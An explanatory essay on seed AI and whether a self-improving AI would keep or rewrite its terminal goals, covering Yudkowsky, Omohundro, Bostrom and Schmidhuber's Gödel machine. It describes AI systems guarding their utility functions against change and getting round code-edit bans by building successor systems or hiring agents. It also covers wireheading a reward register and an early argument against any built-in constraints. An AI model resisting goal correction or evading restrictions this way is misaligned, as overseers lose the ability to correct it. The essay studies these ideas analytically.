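# Was Seed AI Meant to Rewrite Its Own Terminal Goals?

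## What seed AI is, and what "choosing its own objectives" could mean

Seed AI is a hypothetical artificial intelligence that becomes highly intelligent by repeatedly understanding and rewriting its own source code and architecture, the overall plan by which its parts fit together. The American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the name in the late 1990s. This definition follows Yudkowsky (1999), *Re: AI*, a mailing-list message of 24 November. In that message, a seed AI redesigns itself to a higher level of intelligence, then uses the new intelligence to redesign itself again. It continues until it reaches the limits of the available hardware or becomes intelligent enough to create "rapid infrastructure", by which Yudkowsky meant nanotechnology. Foresight Institute's *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*, a notice from 2000 in Yudkowsky's own words, also describes seed AI as an AI that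 can understand and rewrite its source code.

The statistician I. J. Good described a forerunner of the idea, the "intelligence explosion," in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He argued that a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, and so could design better ones. Good's machine starts above the human level, but a seed AI may start far below it, with what Trenor's community wiki article *Seed AI* describes as minimal intelligence, and improve over many rounds of rewriting itself.

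Researchers call the general process recursive self-improvement. According to the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, any sufficiently intelligent AI might manage it, but a seed AI is designed from the start to gain intelligence mainly in this way. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) sorts self-modifying programs into three levels. Some rewrite their code only to disguise it, as computer viruses do to escape detection, and don't improve. Others improve their performance by tuning their parameters against a fitness function, a formula that scores each variant, but their underlying algorithm stays much the same. A recursively self-improving system would also improve its ability to improve itself, and could replace its original algorithm with a different approach several times.

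Yampolskiy uses a compiler example to show how ordinary self-improvement stops producing gains. If a program that makes other programs run faster is applied to its own source code, the first pass might speed it up by 20 percent and the second by 3 percent, but after a few more passes it gets no faster. Recursive self-improvement, if it is possible, would have to avoid that stall.

The 1999 definition covers code, architecture and intelligence, but leaves open what the program aims at and whether that aim may change. In *The Plan to Singularity*, a strategy document Yudkowsky wrote in 2000, a seed AI enhances itself until it can decide what to do next. Two years later, the definition included goals. In *Re: AI:This is how we do it*, Yudkowsky (2002) answered a correspondent who thought of self-improvement and friendliness as separate applications, each running on top of a general AI. He wrote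 that "Seed AI = General AI + self-improving AI + Friendly AI", where "Friendly" means benevolent toward people, and guessed that general intelligence would take 80 percent of the effort and the other two parts 10 percent each. Trenor's article goes further and requires a seed AI to stay stable under its own modifications, "preserving its original goals". Readers can therefore form quite different ideas of whether a seed AI has any say over its goals, depending on which text they read first.

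### Terminal goals, instrumental goals and measures of progress

Most of the confusion lies in the word "objective", which covers several things that a chess program helps to separate.

A terminal goal is one that an agent (a system that chooses actions to reach a goal) pursues for its own sake, such as winning games for the chess program. It is also called a "final goal" or, in Yudkowsky's early writings, a "supergoal". An instrumental goal is one the agent pursues only because it helps with a terminal goal, such as capturing the opponent's queen. According to a glossary entry on LessWrong, a community site about reasoning and AI, people justify an instrumental value by pointing to its consequences, and a terminal value without doing so. Capturing the queen is justified because it makes a win more likely, while winning has no further justification for this program. The entry also warns against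 adding instrumental values together, since the total may count some value more than once. For example, capturing the queen adds no value beyond that of the win it leads to.

The program usually cannot calculate every line of play to checkmate, so it also needs a rough measure of how it is doing mid-game. The traditional measure is material, which counts nine points for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop or knight, and one for a pawn. Such a measure is an instrumental criterion, which the agent uses because it is supposed to track the terminal goal. Alignment Forum's *Terminal Value* gives the example of a simple program that tries to maximize the value of its pieces three turns ahead, while its implicit terminal goal is to win.

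A utility function puts the terminal goal into numbers. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture that the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave in March 2008, defines it as a real-valued function that describes how desirable different outcomes are. For the chess program, let a win be worth 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. The program cannot know how a game will end, so it weights each outcome by its probability and picks the move m with the highest expected utility:

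EU(m) = 1 × P(win | m) + ½ × P(draw | m) + 0 × P(loss | m)

Suppose it has two possible moves. Taking a pawn leads to a win 40 percent of the time and a draw another 40 percent, so its expected utility is 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.60. Sacrificing the queen leads to a win 85 percent of the time and a draw 5 percent, which gives 0.85 + 0.025 = 0.875. The pawn capture scores ten points higher on the material count, but the sacrifice is the right move because its expected utility is higher. A program that could inspect its own code and notice this discrepancy would have good reason to amend the material count or discard it. Its terminal goal would stay the same and would be the reason for the change.

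People treat their means the same way. In Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, someone pockets the car keys to go and buy chocolate, then hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed the shop's supply, and so no longer has a reason to take the keys.

A system's terminal goal is separate from its makers' purpose. A company may build a chess program to make money, but the program does not aim at the company's profits. The Alignment Forum entry uses "terminal value" only for the top of the AI's own hierarchy of goals. According to the entry, the concept also does not usefully apply to every AI. In a simple chess program, the goal of winning is implicit. The program behaves as though it had that goal, and "wants to win" is shorthand for that behavior.

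Whether an activity is a terminal or an instrumental goal depends on the system pursuing it. In *Frontiers of Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky (2000) imagined a seed AI whose one supergoal was Friendliness. Playing chess, rewriting a piece of code and even optimizing itself were all subgoals of subgoals leading up to that supergoal, so winning at chess would be instrumental for this AI.

### The disputed description

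An optimization loop generates variants of a program or model, rates them on an external objective (a score or test that people set) and keeps the best. People often distinguish seed AI from such loops by saying that the loops have fixed external objectives, whereas a seed AI would choose its own.

Recent writing on recursive self-improvement makes a similar distinction. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) make it the central division of *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, their survey of 1,250 papers. "Bounded self-refinement" improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator, while open-ended recursive self-improvement also modifies the criteria or machinery of improvement and has no fixed external anchor. Schlak (2026) wrote in DER SPIEGEL's *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?* that future algorithms could set their own goals and optimize themselves accordingly. According to Scientific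 American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*, people still set the goals for current systems and decide which changes count as progress.

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives a motive for drawing the line here. The essay describes AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, as improving within a fixed framework designed by humans. It then asks what the loss function (the error score that a learning program is trained to reduce) would be for discovering algebra, calculus or quantum mechanics. If no such score exists in advance, a machine that made such discoveries would seem to need objectives that nobody had given it.

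Schlak's article is inconsistent about which objectives an AI would choose for itself. The sentence about algorithms setting their own goals states no limit. Later, Schlak reports the view of Zitong Yang, a computer scientist who wrote a doctoral dissertation on self-improving AI at Stanford. Yang thinks a truly self-learning system would need a single instruction, to develop a superintelligence, and would then break that goal into smaller tasks without help. On this view, people would supply the terminal goal, and the machine would choose only the instrumental ones.

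Chen and colleagues leave a similar gap when they describe a system that rewrites its own definition of "better". A chess program could do that by replacing the material count with a sounder measure of a good position, or by no longer trying to win. The survey's classification cannot separate these cases because, as the survey acknowledges, both of its axes take the objective as given and neither records whether the criterion in use is still the right one.

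"Choosing its own objectives" could therefore mean at least three things.

Choosing its own objectives could mean inventing new terminal goals. A chess program might stop trying to win and start composing elegant endgames for their own sake, or it might come to value playing checkers as well as chess. Its old goal gives it no reason to do either. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, used the checkers case to argue that a rational chess robot would resist adding checkers to its goals because it would then play less chess.

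"Choosing its own objectives" could mean correcting the content of terminal goals that the machine already has. Goal content is what an agent's goals specify at a given moment, which may poorly express what was intended. Omohundro's 2008 lecture gives the example of a chess robot that stores the number of games it has won in a register, a slot in memory. If the programmers write the goal as "make this register as big as possible", the robot can satisfy it by raising the number without playing. If the robot rewrote that goal to refer to games actually won, its terminal goal would change, but most people would call this a repair. Calling it a repair presupposes a standard that stays fixed while the content changes, because otherwise nothing would distinguish correcting a goal from inventing a new one. In this example, the standard is what the programmers meant. A robot that cared only about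 the register would have no motive to consult that standard, so the designers would have to build in concern for it beforehand.

It could also mean devising new instrumental criteria. The chess program might stop counting material and judge positions by king safety, or by an estimate of its winning chances that it has learned from experience. AlphaZero already did the latter. Its developers fixed the rules and what counted as a win, and it learned to evaluate positions through self-play. In this sense, a machine can choose its own objectives without changing its terminal goal or even the external objective that people use to score it. If the disputed description means only this, it is a much weaker claim, because some optimization loops would then count as choosing their objectives too.

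If a chess program starts giving away its queen, it may have found a better way to win, or its goal may no longer be to win. An observer who sees only the moves may not be able to tell which. The program's results over many games would be some evidence, and its code might be better evidence if anyone could identify the goal in it.

### The main texts

"Classical seed AI" is a convenient label for writing from 1998 to about 2014, the year of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, rather than for a single doctrine. Yudkowsky, who wrote most of the early texts, changed his mind while writing them. In *Re: FAQ Additions (Posthuman mind control)*, a message to Bostrom of 24 February, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote, "Your posthumans will find their own goals." In *Re: Goals was: Transparency and IP*, Yudkowsky (2000) recalled having once thought it sufficient to give a system "interim"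 goals, meaning provisional goals that it holds while it works out what it ought to want. By September 2000 he preferred a split design, with one part for the case that an objective morality exists and another for the case that morality is subjective. He took some comfort from having moved from the wholly interim scheme to the split one himself, reasoning that a seed AI built on the split design need not automatically revert to the interim one.

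Omohundro came to the subject later and by another road, from the economic theory of rational choice. A quotation from the period therefore needs its author and its date. The principal texts are these:

- September 1998: Yudkowsky, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, a design document, then about half complete.
- 2000: Yudkowsky, *The Plan to Singularity*, a strategy for getting a seed AI built.
- May 2000: Yudkowsky, *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, a new version of the 1998 design.
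- June 2001: Yudkowsky, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, on the design of benevolent goal systems.
- 2002: Yudkowsky, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, a theory of how a general intelligence fits together.
- October 2007, revised January 2008: Omohundro, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, an economic analysis of self-improving systems.
- 2008: Omohundro, *The Basic AI Drives*, a shorter and less technical account that opens with a chess-playing robot.
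- February 2013: Omohundro, *Rational agents have universal drives*, a restatement that keeps the chess robot.
- 2013: Yudkowsky, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, on the returns from reinvesting intelligence in itself.

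## The view that a self-improving AI keeps its terminal goals

Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, argued that self-improvement pushes very different machines toward the same way of making decisions, and that a machine that decides in this way will protect its terminal goals. He had begun the September lecture with nearly the opposite worry, that a program that keeps rewriting itself might be impossible to predict because someone who understands today's version may not understand the next one. Over the next six months he developed the argument in a lecture at Stanford and a conference talk in Memphis.

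### Omohundro's argument

This view starts from the economic model of a rational agent. Such an agent has a utility function, which encodes its preferences, and a separate probability distribution, which encodes its beliefs about the world and the likely effects of its actions. In this model, learning changes the agent's beliefs but not its preferences. For example, when a chess program loses to an opening it had rated as harmless, it lowers its estimate of its chances against that opening, but the loss gives it no reason to value winning any less.

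Programmers do not usually design AI systems to maximize expected utility. They use neural networks, evolutionary algorithms, theorem provers and many other methods. Omohundro answered that a system is worse off for departing from the expected-utility model. Suppose an agent prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. It will drive around the loop indefinitely, using up time and fuel without ending up better off by its own standards. Omohundro called such a weakness a vulnerability. He relied on a theorem from economics that an agent with no vulnerabilities must behave as though it maximized expected utility.

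Evolution removes vulnerabilities only where circumstances expose them. Omohundro recalled a bird that attacked its reflection in a shiny car bumper every day for a month. A self-improving system could search for its weaknesses before it met a situation that exposed them, and would have an incentive to fix any that were worth fixing.

Such a repair can change what the agent prefers, because the traveler must give up one of the three preferences to leave the loop. The argument that an agent will keep its goals therefore applies only once its preferences are coherent, and it leaves open how they become coherent.

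Omohundro set out the next steps of the argument most clearly in Memphis in March 2008. Most of a chess program's actions affect a single game, but a change to its own software or hardware affects every game it plays afterward. A rewrite that speeds up its search benefits it for the rest of its existence, but if the same rewrite slightly alters its goal, it may behave badly by its present standards for just as long. He expected such systems to study themselves in detail before changing anything.

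The phrase "by its present standards" carries most of the argument. When the agent compares its possible futures, the only preferences it has are its present ones. Let U₀ be its present utility function, and let P(f | m) be the probability of a future f if the agent makes modification m. The agent scores the modification as

EU(m) = Σ P(f | m) × U₀(f), summed over all possible futures f.

A modification might replace U₀ with a new function U₁, and the agent might correctly predict that its later self would rate the results very highly. But the current agent still scores those results with U₀. The replacement affects its choice only through P(f | m), by changing how the later agent would behave, and an agent that pursues U₁ will usually bring about less of what U₀ rewards.

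The formula supports the conclusion that an agent resists a change of goals to the extent that the change would lead to outcomes its present utility function rates lower. Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, went too far in calling any change to the utility function "a disaster for the system". His reason was that all later actions would then aim at things that the present function does not rate highly, but a chess program would go on playing almost exactly as before if the value of a draw fell from 0.50 to 0.49.

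In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) concluded that self-improving systems would clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. An agent has to know what its goal is to protect it. In a simple chess program, the goal of winning is only implicit in the search routine, and if the program replaced that routine, the goal could disappear. The program can also foresee that its later versions will modify themselves. Those modifications will reliably serve its present goal only if it has made that goal clear to the later versions.

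The last step is to guard the utility function. In the Memphis talk, Omohundro imagined an agent that loves books until a mutation, or a suggestion from a malicious arsonist, gives it the goal of burning them. It would then work against what it had wanted. He expected systems to prevent this by copying their utility functions and locking the copies in safe places. By 2013, he was calling the utility function the most precious part of a system.

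Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. A designer could counteract them by choosing the utility function carefully. Omohundro doubted that forbidding a system to edit its code would work. He told the Stanford audience that a system that stood to gain from improving itself could build a second system with the new design, or hire outside agents to act for it. It could also run improved code through an interpreter, a program that executes other code, and leave its own source untouched. He therefore meant the argument to cover any sufficiently powerful AI with goals, including those whose makers did not intend to build a seed AI.

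### A chess program compares its options

For his September lecture, Omohundro gave a chess program a very simple utility function: the total number of games it wins in a given future. Some illustrative figures show how such a program would rate different changes to itself. Suppose it has time for 10,000 more games and wins half of those it plays. It is considering four modifications:

- A better search algorithm would take as long to write and install as 200 games, and would raise its win rate to 60 percent.
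- A new way of valuing positions, learned from past games, would replace the material count. The learning would take as long as 500 games and raise the win rate to 64 percent.
- An added goal of winning at checkers would lead it to split its games evenly between chess and checkers. It would win 90 percent of the checkers games.
- A complete switch to checkers would put all 10,000 games into checkers, again with a 90 percent win rate.

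| Modification | Chess games played | Expected score by the present goal | Expected score by the goal after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Better search | 9,800 | 5,880 | 5,880 |
| New valuation of positions | 9,500 | 6,080 | 6,080 |
| Chess and checkers | 5,000 | 2,500 | 7,000 |
| Checkers only | 0 | 0 | 9,000 |

The program chooses by the third column, so if it can make only one change, it adopts the new valuation. The switch to checkers has the highest figure in the last column, but the program rejects it because a checkers win is worth nothing to it now. It does so even if it knows about the higher figure and is quite sure its later self would have no regrets.

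A useful change is worth making only if enough games remain. With N games left, the program should switch to the better search only if 0.6 × (N − 200) is greater than 0.5 × N, which means N must be above 1,200. Omohundro made the general point in 2013 that an efficiency improvement uses resources once but brings benefits for the rest of the system's life, so it is worth more the sooner the system makes it.

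The example also shows that such an agent would accept some risk to its goal when the expected gain is large enough. Suppose the new search code had a 10 percent chance of corrupting the goal so badly that the program never tried to win at chess again. The expected number of wins would be 0.9 × 5,880 = 5,292, which is still better than making no change. But if the program could remove the risk by checking the code for the time it takes to play another 100 games, the expected number would rise to 0.6 × 9,700 = 5,820. It would do the checking, because it would lose fewer expected wins to the delay than to the risk.

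### Having the ability without the motive

Yudkowsky (2006) reached a similar conclusion without using economics in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter drafted for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In 2001 he had described much the same reasoning as a fault that designers should avoid. By 2006 he was using it to answer people who told him that Friendly AI was impossible because a powerful enough AI could edit its source code and break any constraint its makers had set.

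Yudkowsky thought this objection rested on a mistake he called the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake. The fallacy is to conclude that because a superintelligence could make cheesecakes the size of cities, the future will be full of them, without asking whether the superintelligence would want to make any. Likewise, an AI with free access to its code could change its goals, but this "does not imply the AI has the motive to change its own motives." He wrote that he would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy committing murder, because he currently prefers that other people not die. Someone who took the pill might be content afterward, but that prospect would not motivate a person who still objects to murder.

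Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the example of offering Gandhi the pill to argue that most utility functions should be stable under reflection. By this they meant that an agent that examined its own utility function would choose to keep it, provided it could correctly predict the results of its self-modifications. An agent that mispredicts them may change its goals by accident.

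The murder pill is an extreme case because the new motive opposes the old one. People would object much less to a pill that made them enjoy opera. Most people have many desires, and a taste for opera might satisfy several of them without interfering much with the rest. The chess program has only one terminal goal, so any time it spent on a new one would be time taken from chess. The pill example therefore supports goal preservation most strongly for agents with few terminal goals, or for changes that would be seriously harmful by the agent's current preferences.

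Another example in the chapter concerns the hope that a machine will adopt better goals once it is intelligent enough to recognize them. Yudkowsky discussed pulp-era magazine covers that showed insect-like aliens carrying off women in torn dresses. An illustrator might argue that aliens originally attracted to hard exoskeletons would notice that human skin was nicer and re-engineer themselves to like it. Yudkowsky asked why they would want to. An alien that finds exoskeletons attractive has no standard by which soft skin is nicer, unless natural selection happened to give it one. To adopt better goals on its own initiative, a machine would similarly need a standard that already ranked those goals higher.

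Yudkowsky's claim is narrower than Omohundro's. He advised against generalizing about what "AIs" will want, because the range of possible minds is enormous. He thought the task was to choose a particular design that people had reason to expect would have good effects. He argued that such a design could stay "knowably stable in its goals" through many self-modifications, without claiming that every AI would.

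This kind of stability would require an AI that hardly ever made a mistake when editing itself. Yudkowsky drew on the way engineers check computer chips. A chip with 155 million transistors cannot be patched after it ships, so engineers prove the design is correct. A person chooses the intermediate steps, a theorem-proving program fills in the details, and a simple verifier checks every line. A machine-checked proof of ten billion steps is as reliable as one of ten steps. An AI that could both invent large designs and verify them in this way might edit itself just as reliably.

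Each edit has to preserve the AI's goals with very high reliability, because the risks accumulate. Yudkowsky and colleagues considered an AI that makes a million code changes in a row. If each change had an independent one-in-a-million chance of ruining its goals, the chance of getting through all of them would be only about 37 percent. They thought strong guarantees might still be possible, because a chip runs code almost perfectly predictably. The guarantees would cover what an AI is trying to do, not whether it succeeds. Nobody could have established by inspecting Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, that it would beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, but they might have established that it searched for winning positions rather than losing ones.

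### Goal-content integrity

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called this tendency goal-content integrity. He reasoned that an agent is more likely to act in the future to achieve its present final goals if it still has them then, so it has an instrumental reason now to prevent changes to them. He limited the argument to final goals and noted that an intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals as it learns.

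Bostrom counted goal-content integrity among the convergent instrumental goals, which would help an agent achieve almost any final goal. For software, he considered preserving final goals in a sense more basic than survival. A program that can copy itself exactly may lose little when one copy stops running, provided the others pursue the same goal. Such programs might also swap memories, download skills and radically alter their personalities, so Bostrom suggested that it might make more sense to identify an agent by its final values than by its body, memories or abilities. On that account, changing its final goals would come close to ending the agent, even though it could survive rewriting almost everything else about itself.

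Bostrom also had reservations about Omohundro's word "drive", which suggests an inner urge that willpower may occasionally resist. Filing a tax return is useful to people with many different aims, but nobody would say that people have a drive to do it. Bostrom's version makes it clearer that goal-content integrity depends on an agent's reasoning. An agent that does not model its own future, or does not connect its future goals with its future actions, would not have this reason to keep its goals. Both Bostrom and Omohundro allowed for exceptions, such as changing a goal to make a commitment credible.

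People often seem happy to let their final goals drift, which looks like evidence against a tendency to preserve them. Bostrom suggested that this might often be because people do not know precisely what their final goals are. This fits Omohundro's view that a system must clarify its goals before it can protect them. If Bostrom is right, human behavior is weak evidence about an agent whose goals are explicit.

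### The Gödel machine

When Yudkowsky proposed that an AI might prove its modifications safe, he referred readers to a related design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical computer that can rewrite its own software, including the part that decides on rewrites, as soon as it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The design is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical formulas that refer to themselves.

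The machine's initial software has two main parts. One is an ordinary problem solver that deals with the outside world, and it may be quite poor at its job. The other is a proof searcher, which works from a list of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the initial software itself, whatever the designers know about the environment, and a utility function u. A typical choice is the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

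u(s, Env) = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here, s is the state of the machine, Env is the state of its environment, r is the reward received at each time step, t is the current time and T is the end of the machine's life. If a chess machine received a reward of 1 for each win and 0 otherwise, u would be its expected number of future wins.

The searcher generates candidate programs together with possible proofs about them. It is looking for a proof of what Schmidhuber called a target theorem, which in simplified form reads:

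u(switch to the new program) > u(keep the present software and go on searching)

When the proof searcher finds a proof that justifies switching to a new program, a checking routine confirms that there is still time to switch and hands control to that program. The new program may overwrite all of the old software, including the proof searcher, but it cannot overwrite a few areas of storage, such as the clock and the record of incoming data.

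The right-hand side of the theorem, the utility of keeping the present software, includes the chance of finding an even better rewrite later, so a proof of the theorem also shows that waiting would be worse. Schmidhuber concluded that each rewrite is globally optimal, given the utility function, the machine's limited resources and its initial way of searching, and assuming that the axioms are consistent. The machine does not need to calculate either utility exactly. For example, it might easily prove that making part of the proof searcher twice as fast is worth the short time the change takes.

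The same condition applies to later rewrites. Schmidhuber wrote that the machine makes a first change only if it can prove the change useful given all its later consequences, including the further self-changes it leads to. This was his reply to the worry that a change harmless in itself could allow a destructive one afterward.

The utility function is part of the software, so the machine may rewrite that too. Schmidhuber said so explicitly, on the condition that the new function is provably better according to the old one. When asked whether the machine could switch to a "bogus" utility function that made unfounded promises of large near-term rewards, he answered that it could not, because it would first have to prove the switch useful by its present function. In the chess example, the 9,000 points that a checkers program would award itself are therefore not part of the proof.

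Some rewrites of the utility function could meet the condition. Schmidhuber's function accounts for the resources that computation uses, so a formula that ranked every possible future in the same order but ran faster could be provably better. This rewrite would leave the machine's terminal goal unchanged.

Schmidhuber also described a relaxed version of the rule, in which "greater than" becomes "greater than or equal to", so the machine rewrites itself once it has proved that the change will not make things worse. This version would protect goals slightly less. Suppose a chess machine whose only goal is winning proves that it would win just as often if it also preferred elegant checkmates whenever two moves were equally sure to win. The strict rule would block the new preference because it brings no gain, while the relaxed rule would allow it.

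The machine's intelligence has no such protection. Schmidhuber noted that in some uninteresting environments a machine earns the most reward by becoming dumb. If it gets the maximum reward by repeating one action as quickly as possible, such as triggering a pleasure center, it may delete most of its software, including its proof searcher. The deletion would pass the test set by its utility function, even though the machine could not consider any further changes afterward. The test also doesn't compare the utility function with what the programmers intended, so it would not stop a chess robot from inflating its own win register if the function rewarded that.

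The Gödel machine shows that the view is at least coherent, since a program can have almost unlimited freedom to rewrite itself and still judge every rewrite by the goal it has at the time. The design is much weaker evidence about what real systems will do. The machine can make only the changes it can prove useful, and a realistic version would also run short of time and memory. Results in logic also limit what a system can prove about its own reasoning, which makes long chains of rewrites more difficult. Yudkowsky and colleagues cited the design with approval but called it a toy system.

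### What the agent may still revise

Keeping a terminal goal fixed leaves a self-improving AI free to change nearly everything else about itself:

- Code: Omohundro expected such systems to find optimizations too complicated for human programmers. They might, for example, store data in compressed form in main memory and unpack it in the cache, a smaller memory between main memory and the processor.
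- Hardware: Schmidhuber imagined a machine with a lifespan of 100 years that proves it should spend the first ten building itself a faster computer.
- Memories: Omohundro treated a memory as something whose only purpose is to improve future decisions. A system might keep everything it had learned from meeting a tiger, compress less important experiences and forget those that could never matter again.
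- Heuristics and methods of reasoning: A Gödel machine may change the order in which it tries out proofs, add useful theorems to its axioms, or divide its time differently between searching for proofs and acting.
- Subgoals: Schmidhuber's example is an agent with an empty fridge at eight in the evening, half an hour before the shops close. It adopts the goal of getting to the supermarket at once and leaves the details of the route for later. Omohundro thought that the search for new subgoals might even give rise to music, love and poetry.
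- Measures of progress: The chess program may replace its material count with any measure that leads to more wins.

Omohundro proposed a "resource balance principle" for dividing a system's resources among its parts. At the best allocation, a little more of a resource would raise expected utility by the same amount whichever part received it. If the chess program would win more games by spending an extra second per move on searching ahead than on judging positions, it should shift time from judging to searching until the two gains are equal. The terminal goal determines how gains in different parts compare, so the system can reorganize itself completely without having to reconsider that goal.

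An AI of this kind would choose almost all of its own instrumental goals, and might even replace subgoals that its designers had written.

It is less clear whether changing how a goal is encoded preserves it. On Omohundro's account, a system whose goal is implicit in its code will try to write it out as an explicit utility function, which may require details that the old code never specified. The chess robot in Omohundro's 2013 essay is supposed to win as many games as possible "against good players". An explicit function needs a rule for who counts as a good player, and a low bar would let the robot collect easy wins against beginners. The robot can copy this rule if the old code contains one. Otherwise, several utility functions may fit its past behavior equally well, and the aim of preserving its present goal gives it no way to choose among them.

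## The view that a seed AI should work out its own goals

When Yudkowsky first wrote about seed AI, he wanted programmers to give it no terminal goal. The contents list of *Coding a Transhuman AI*, which he announced on 7 September 1998, includes a section on "Interim Goal Systems" and another headed "The Prime Directive: No Asimov Laws". The robots in Isaac Asimov's science fiction have three built-in laws to keep them harmless and obedient. Yudkowsky instructed programmers not to build in any such laws: "Never allow arbitrary, illogical, or untruthful goals to enter the AI."

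He thought a goal without a justification would not last in a mind that could rewrite itself, and he expected a smarter mind to discover goals that had one. The AI would find its terminal goal by reasoning, much as it might find a law of physics, rather than pick one it liked.

### The Prime Directive

The Australian writer Damien Broderick called the directive "really silly". He asked how any limited human could know in advance which goals another intelligence would regard as arbitrary or illogical, since that depends on what it believes. For example, someone who thinks the world is flat has a good reason not to walk toward the horizon, but no longer has it after learning that the world is round.

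Broderick also doubted that anyone had ever taken Asimov's laws seriously. Yudkowsky replied on 11 September that he heard about them all the time, and that he now had to worry about venture capitalists and managers as well as AI researchers. He called such absolute orders "coercions". He thought they were irrational in themselves, and that an AI with some irrationality built in would become irrational in ways its makers did not expect. Broderick had recommended John Sladek's comic novels about robots that escape their restraints. Yudkowsky thought readers would conclude that robots need more restraints, even though the restraints might have driven the robots insane.

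The next day Yudkowsky conceded that the directive might depend too much on context, and he offered a blunter version. Programmers should use no coercions and tell no lies, triple-check all the reasoning about goals, make sure the AI knows it is fallible, and otherwise "let the AI make up its own bloody mind." This partly answers Broderick's objection, because programmers can more easily tell whether they are lying or giving an absolute order than what a superior mind would find arbitrary. But they would still be checking the AI's reasoning by human standards.

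Another correspondent, Michael Lorrey, suggested giving the AI a single rule, to do whatever best served its own long-term rational self-interest. He expected this would lead it to treat others decently. Yudkowsky rejected the idea on 14 September, arguing that any rule the AI could not think of on its own, using only logic, was a coercion, however well it worked for humans. He ruled out even a basic rule to serve people or the truth, and wrote that the AI would have to guess. When Lorrey objected that the AI must have at least one primary goal, Yudkowsky answered that the programmer did not have to force one on it.

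### Acting for an unknown goal

An AI with no goals would seem to have no reason to do anything. The interim goal system was Yudkowsky's way of getting it started, and he explained the reasoning to Bostrom in February 1999.

The AI considers two possibilities: either at least one goal has real value, or every goal has a value of zero. Let p be the probability that at least one has value. If none does, no choice is better than any other, so that possibility adds nothing to a comparison between choices. The expected value of a choice a is then

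EV(a) = p × V(a) + (1 − p) × 0 = p × V(a)

where V(a) is how good the choice would be if some goal does have value. Because p multiplies every choice alike, it cannot change their order unless it is zero. If V is 30 for one choice and 10 for another, the first is three times as good whether p is 1 percent or 90 percent. The AI can therefore act as if some goal has value without assuming that one does.

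The AI still does not know which goal that is, so it cannot yet work out V(a). Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence would be more likely than any existing mind to discover the goal and act on it, so creating one becomes an instrumental goal. If the AI knew nothing about the unknown goal, then for every possible goal that favored an action there could be another that opposed it equally, and V(a) might be the same for all choices. Only the assumption that a superintelligence would serve the goal, whatever it is, gives the AI a reason to prefer one choice over another.

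In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) expected AIs to act on interim goals up to some unknown point. After that, a superintelligence would act on "External" goals, which it would know, rather than hypothesize, to have value. He had no idea what these goals would be, though he thought the experience of pleasure was the most plausible candidate.

In one sense, the AI has a terminal goal from the start, which is to bring about whatever has value. It would supply the content of that goal by discovering what has value, but it could no more choose the answer than a mathematician can choose which numbers are prime.

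Yudkowsky did not promise that people would like the answer. He gave a "moderate probability" to a superintelligence becoming certain that all goals have zero value, in which case its interim goals would collapse and it would stop acting. He also wrote that if a superintelligence had a use for atoms and did not consider humans valuable, "we're dead." He saw excellent arguments on both sides of each question.

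Fabulich (1999), in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, found a gap in the logic. Dan Fabulich pointed out that a goal might have value to one agent and to nobody else. This possibility does not drop out of the comparison as the zero-value case does. If q is its probability and S(a) is the value of a choice to the agent who is choosing, the formula becomes

EV(a) = p × V(a) + q × S(a)

where p now covers only goals that have value for everyone. The balance between p and q can now decide what the agent should do. Fabulich imagined that the AI might break him down for spare parts. Suppose he gave the project a value of +10 if there is a goal that is valuable for everyone, and −20 if value is relative to each agent. He should then support it only if he thought the first possibility more than twice as likely as the second. On his view, he and the AI could disagree about the spare parts and both be correct.

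The computer scientist Bill Hibbard later raised a more general objection against the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had helped found in 2000. A defender of the institute's guidelines described them as being about minds that derive their own values. Hibbard's reply, which he lists in *SIAI critique*, was that a mind can derive values only from other values. The interim goal system seems open to the same objection. Its designer must make the AI act on the unknown goal instead of ignoring it, and must give the AI some way to recognize the goal. Those decisions guide the AI's behavior much as a built-in terminal goal would.

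### Why Yudkowsky expected imposed goals to fail

Yudkowsky argued against imposing goals on an AI because it might lose any of its goals when it changes its architecture. The AI can reason its way back to a lost goal if the goal has a justification, but not if a programmer simply typed it in. An arbitrary goal therefore lasts only if it survives every redesign.

In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky guessed that there was an 85 percent chance that rational goals become certain to win out at some point, at least in AIs that humans could design. Even without such a point, he thought they were "near-certain" to win out. By the same reasoning, he called it wishful thinking for people to expect their superintelligent future selves to still enjoy chocolate.

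Bostrom proposed a compromise in their February exchange. Designers could give an AI respect for human rights as a fundamental value, and if an objective morality existed, the AI would discover it and change its values anyway. Yudkowsky could accept this as the outcome of the debate, but he worried about conflicts within the AI. An AI with the built-in goal "make humans happy" would also know that its programmers had put the goal there, and would use that knowledge to form its own interim version. The two versions would probably have slightly different priorities and might conflict.

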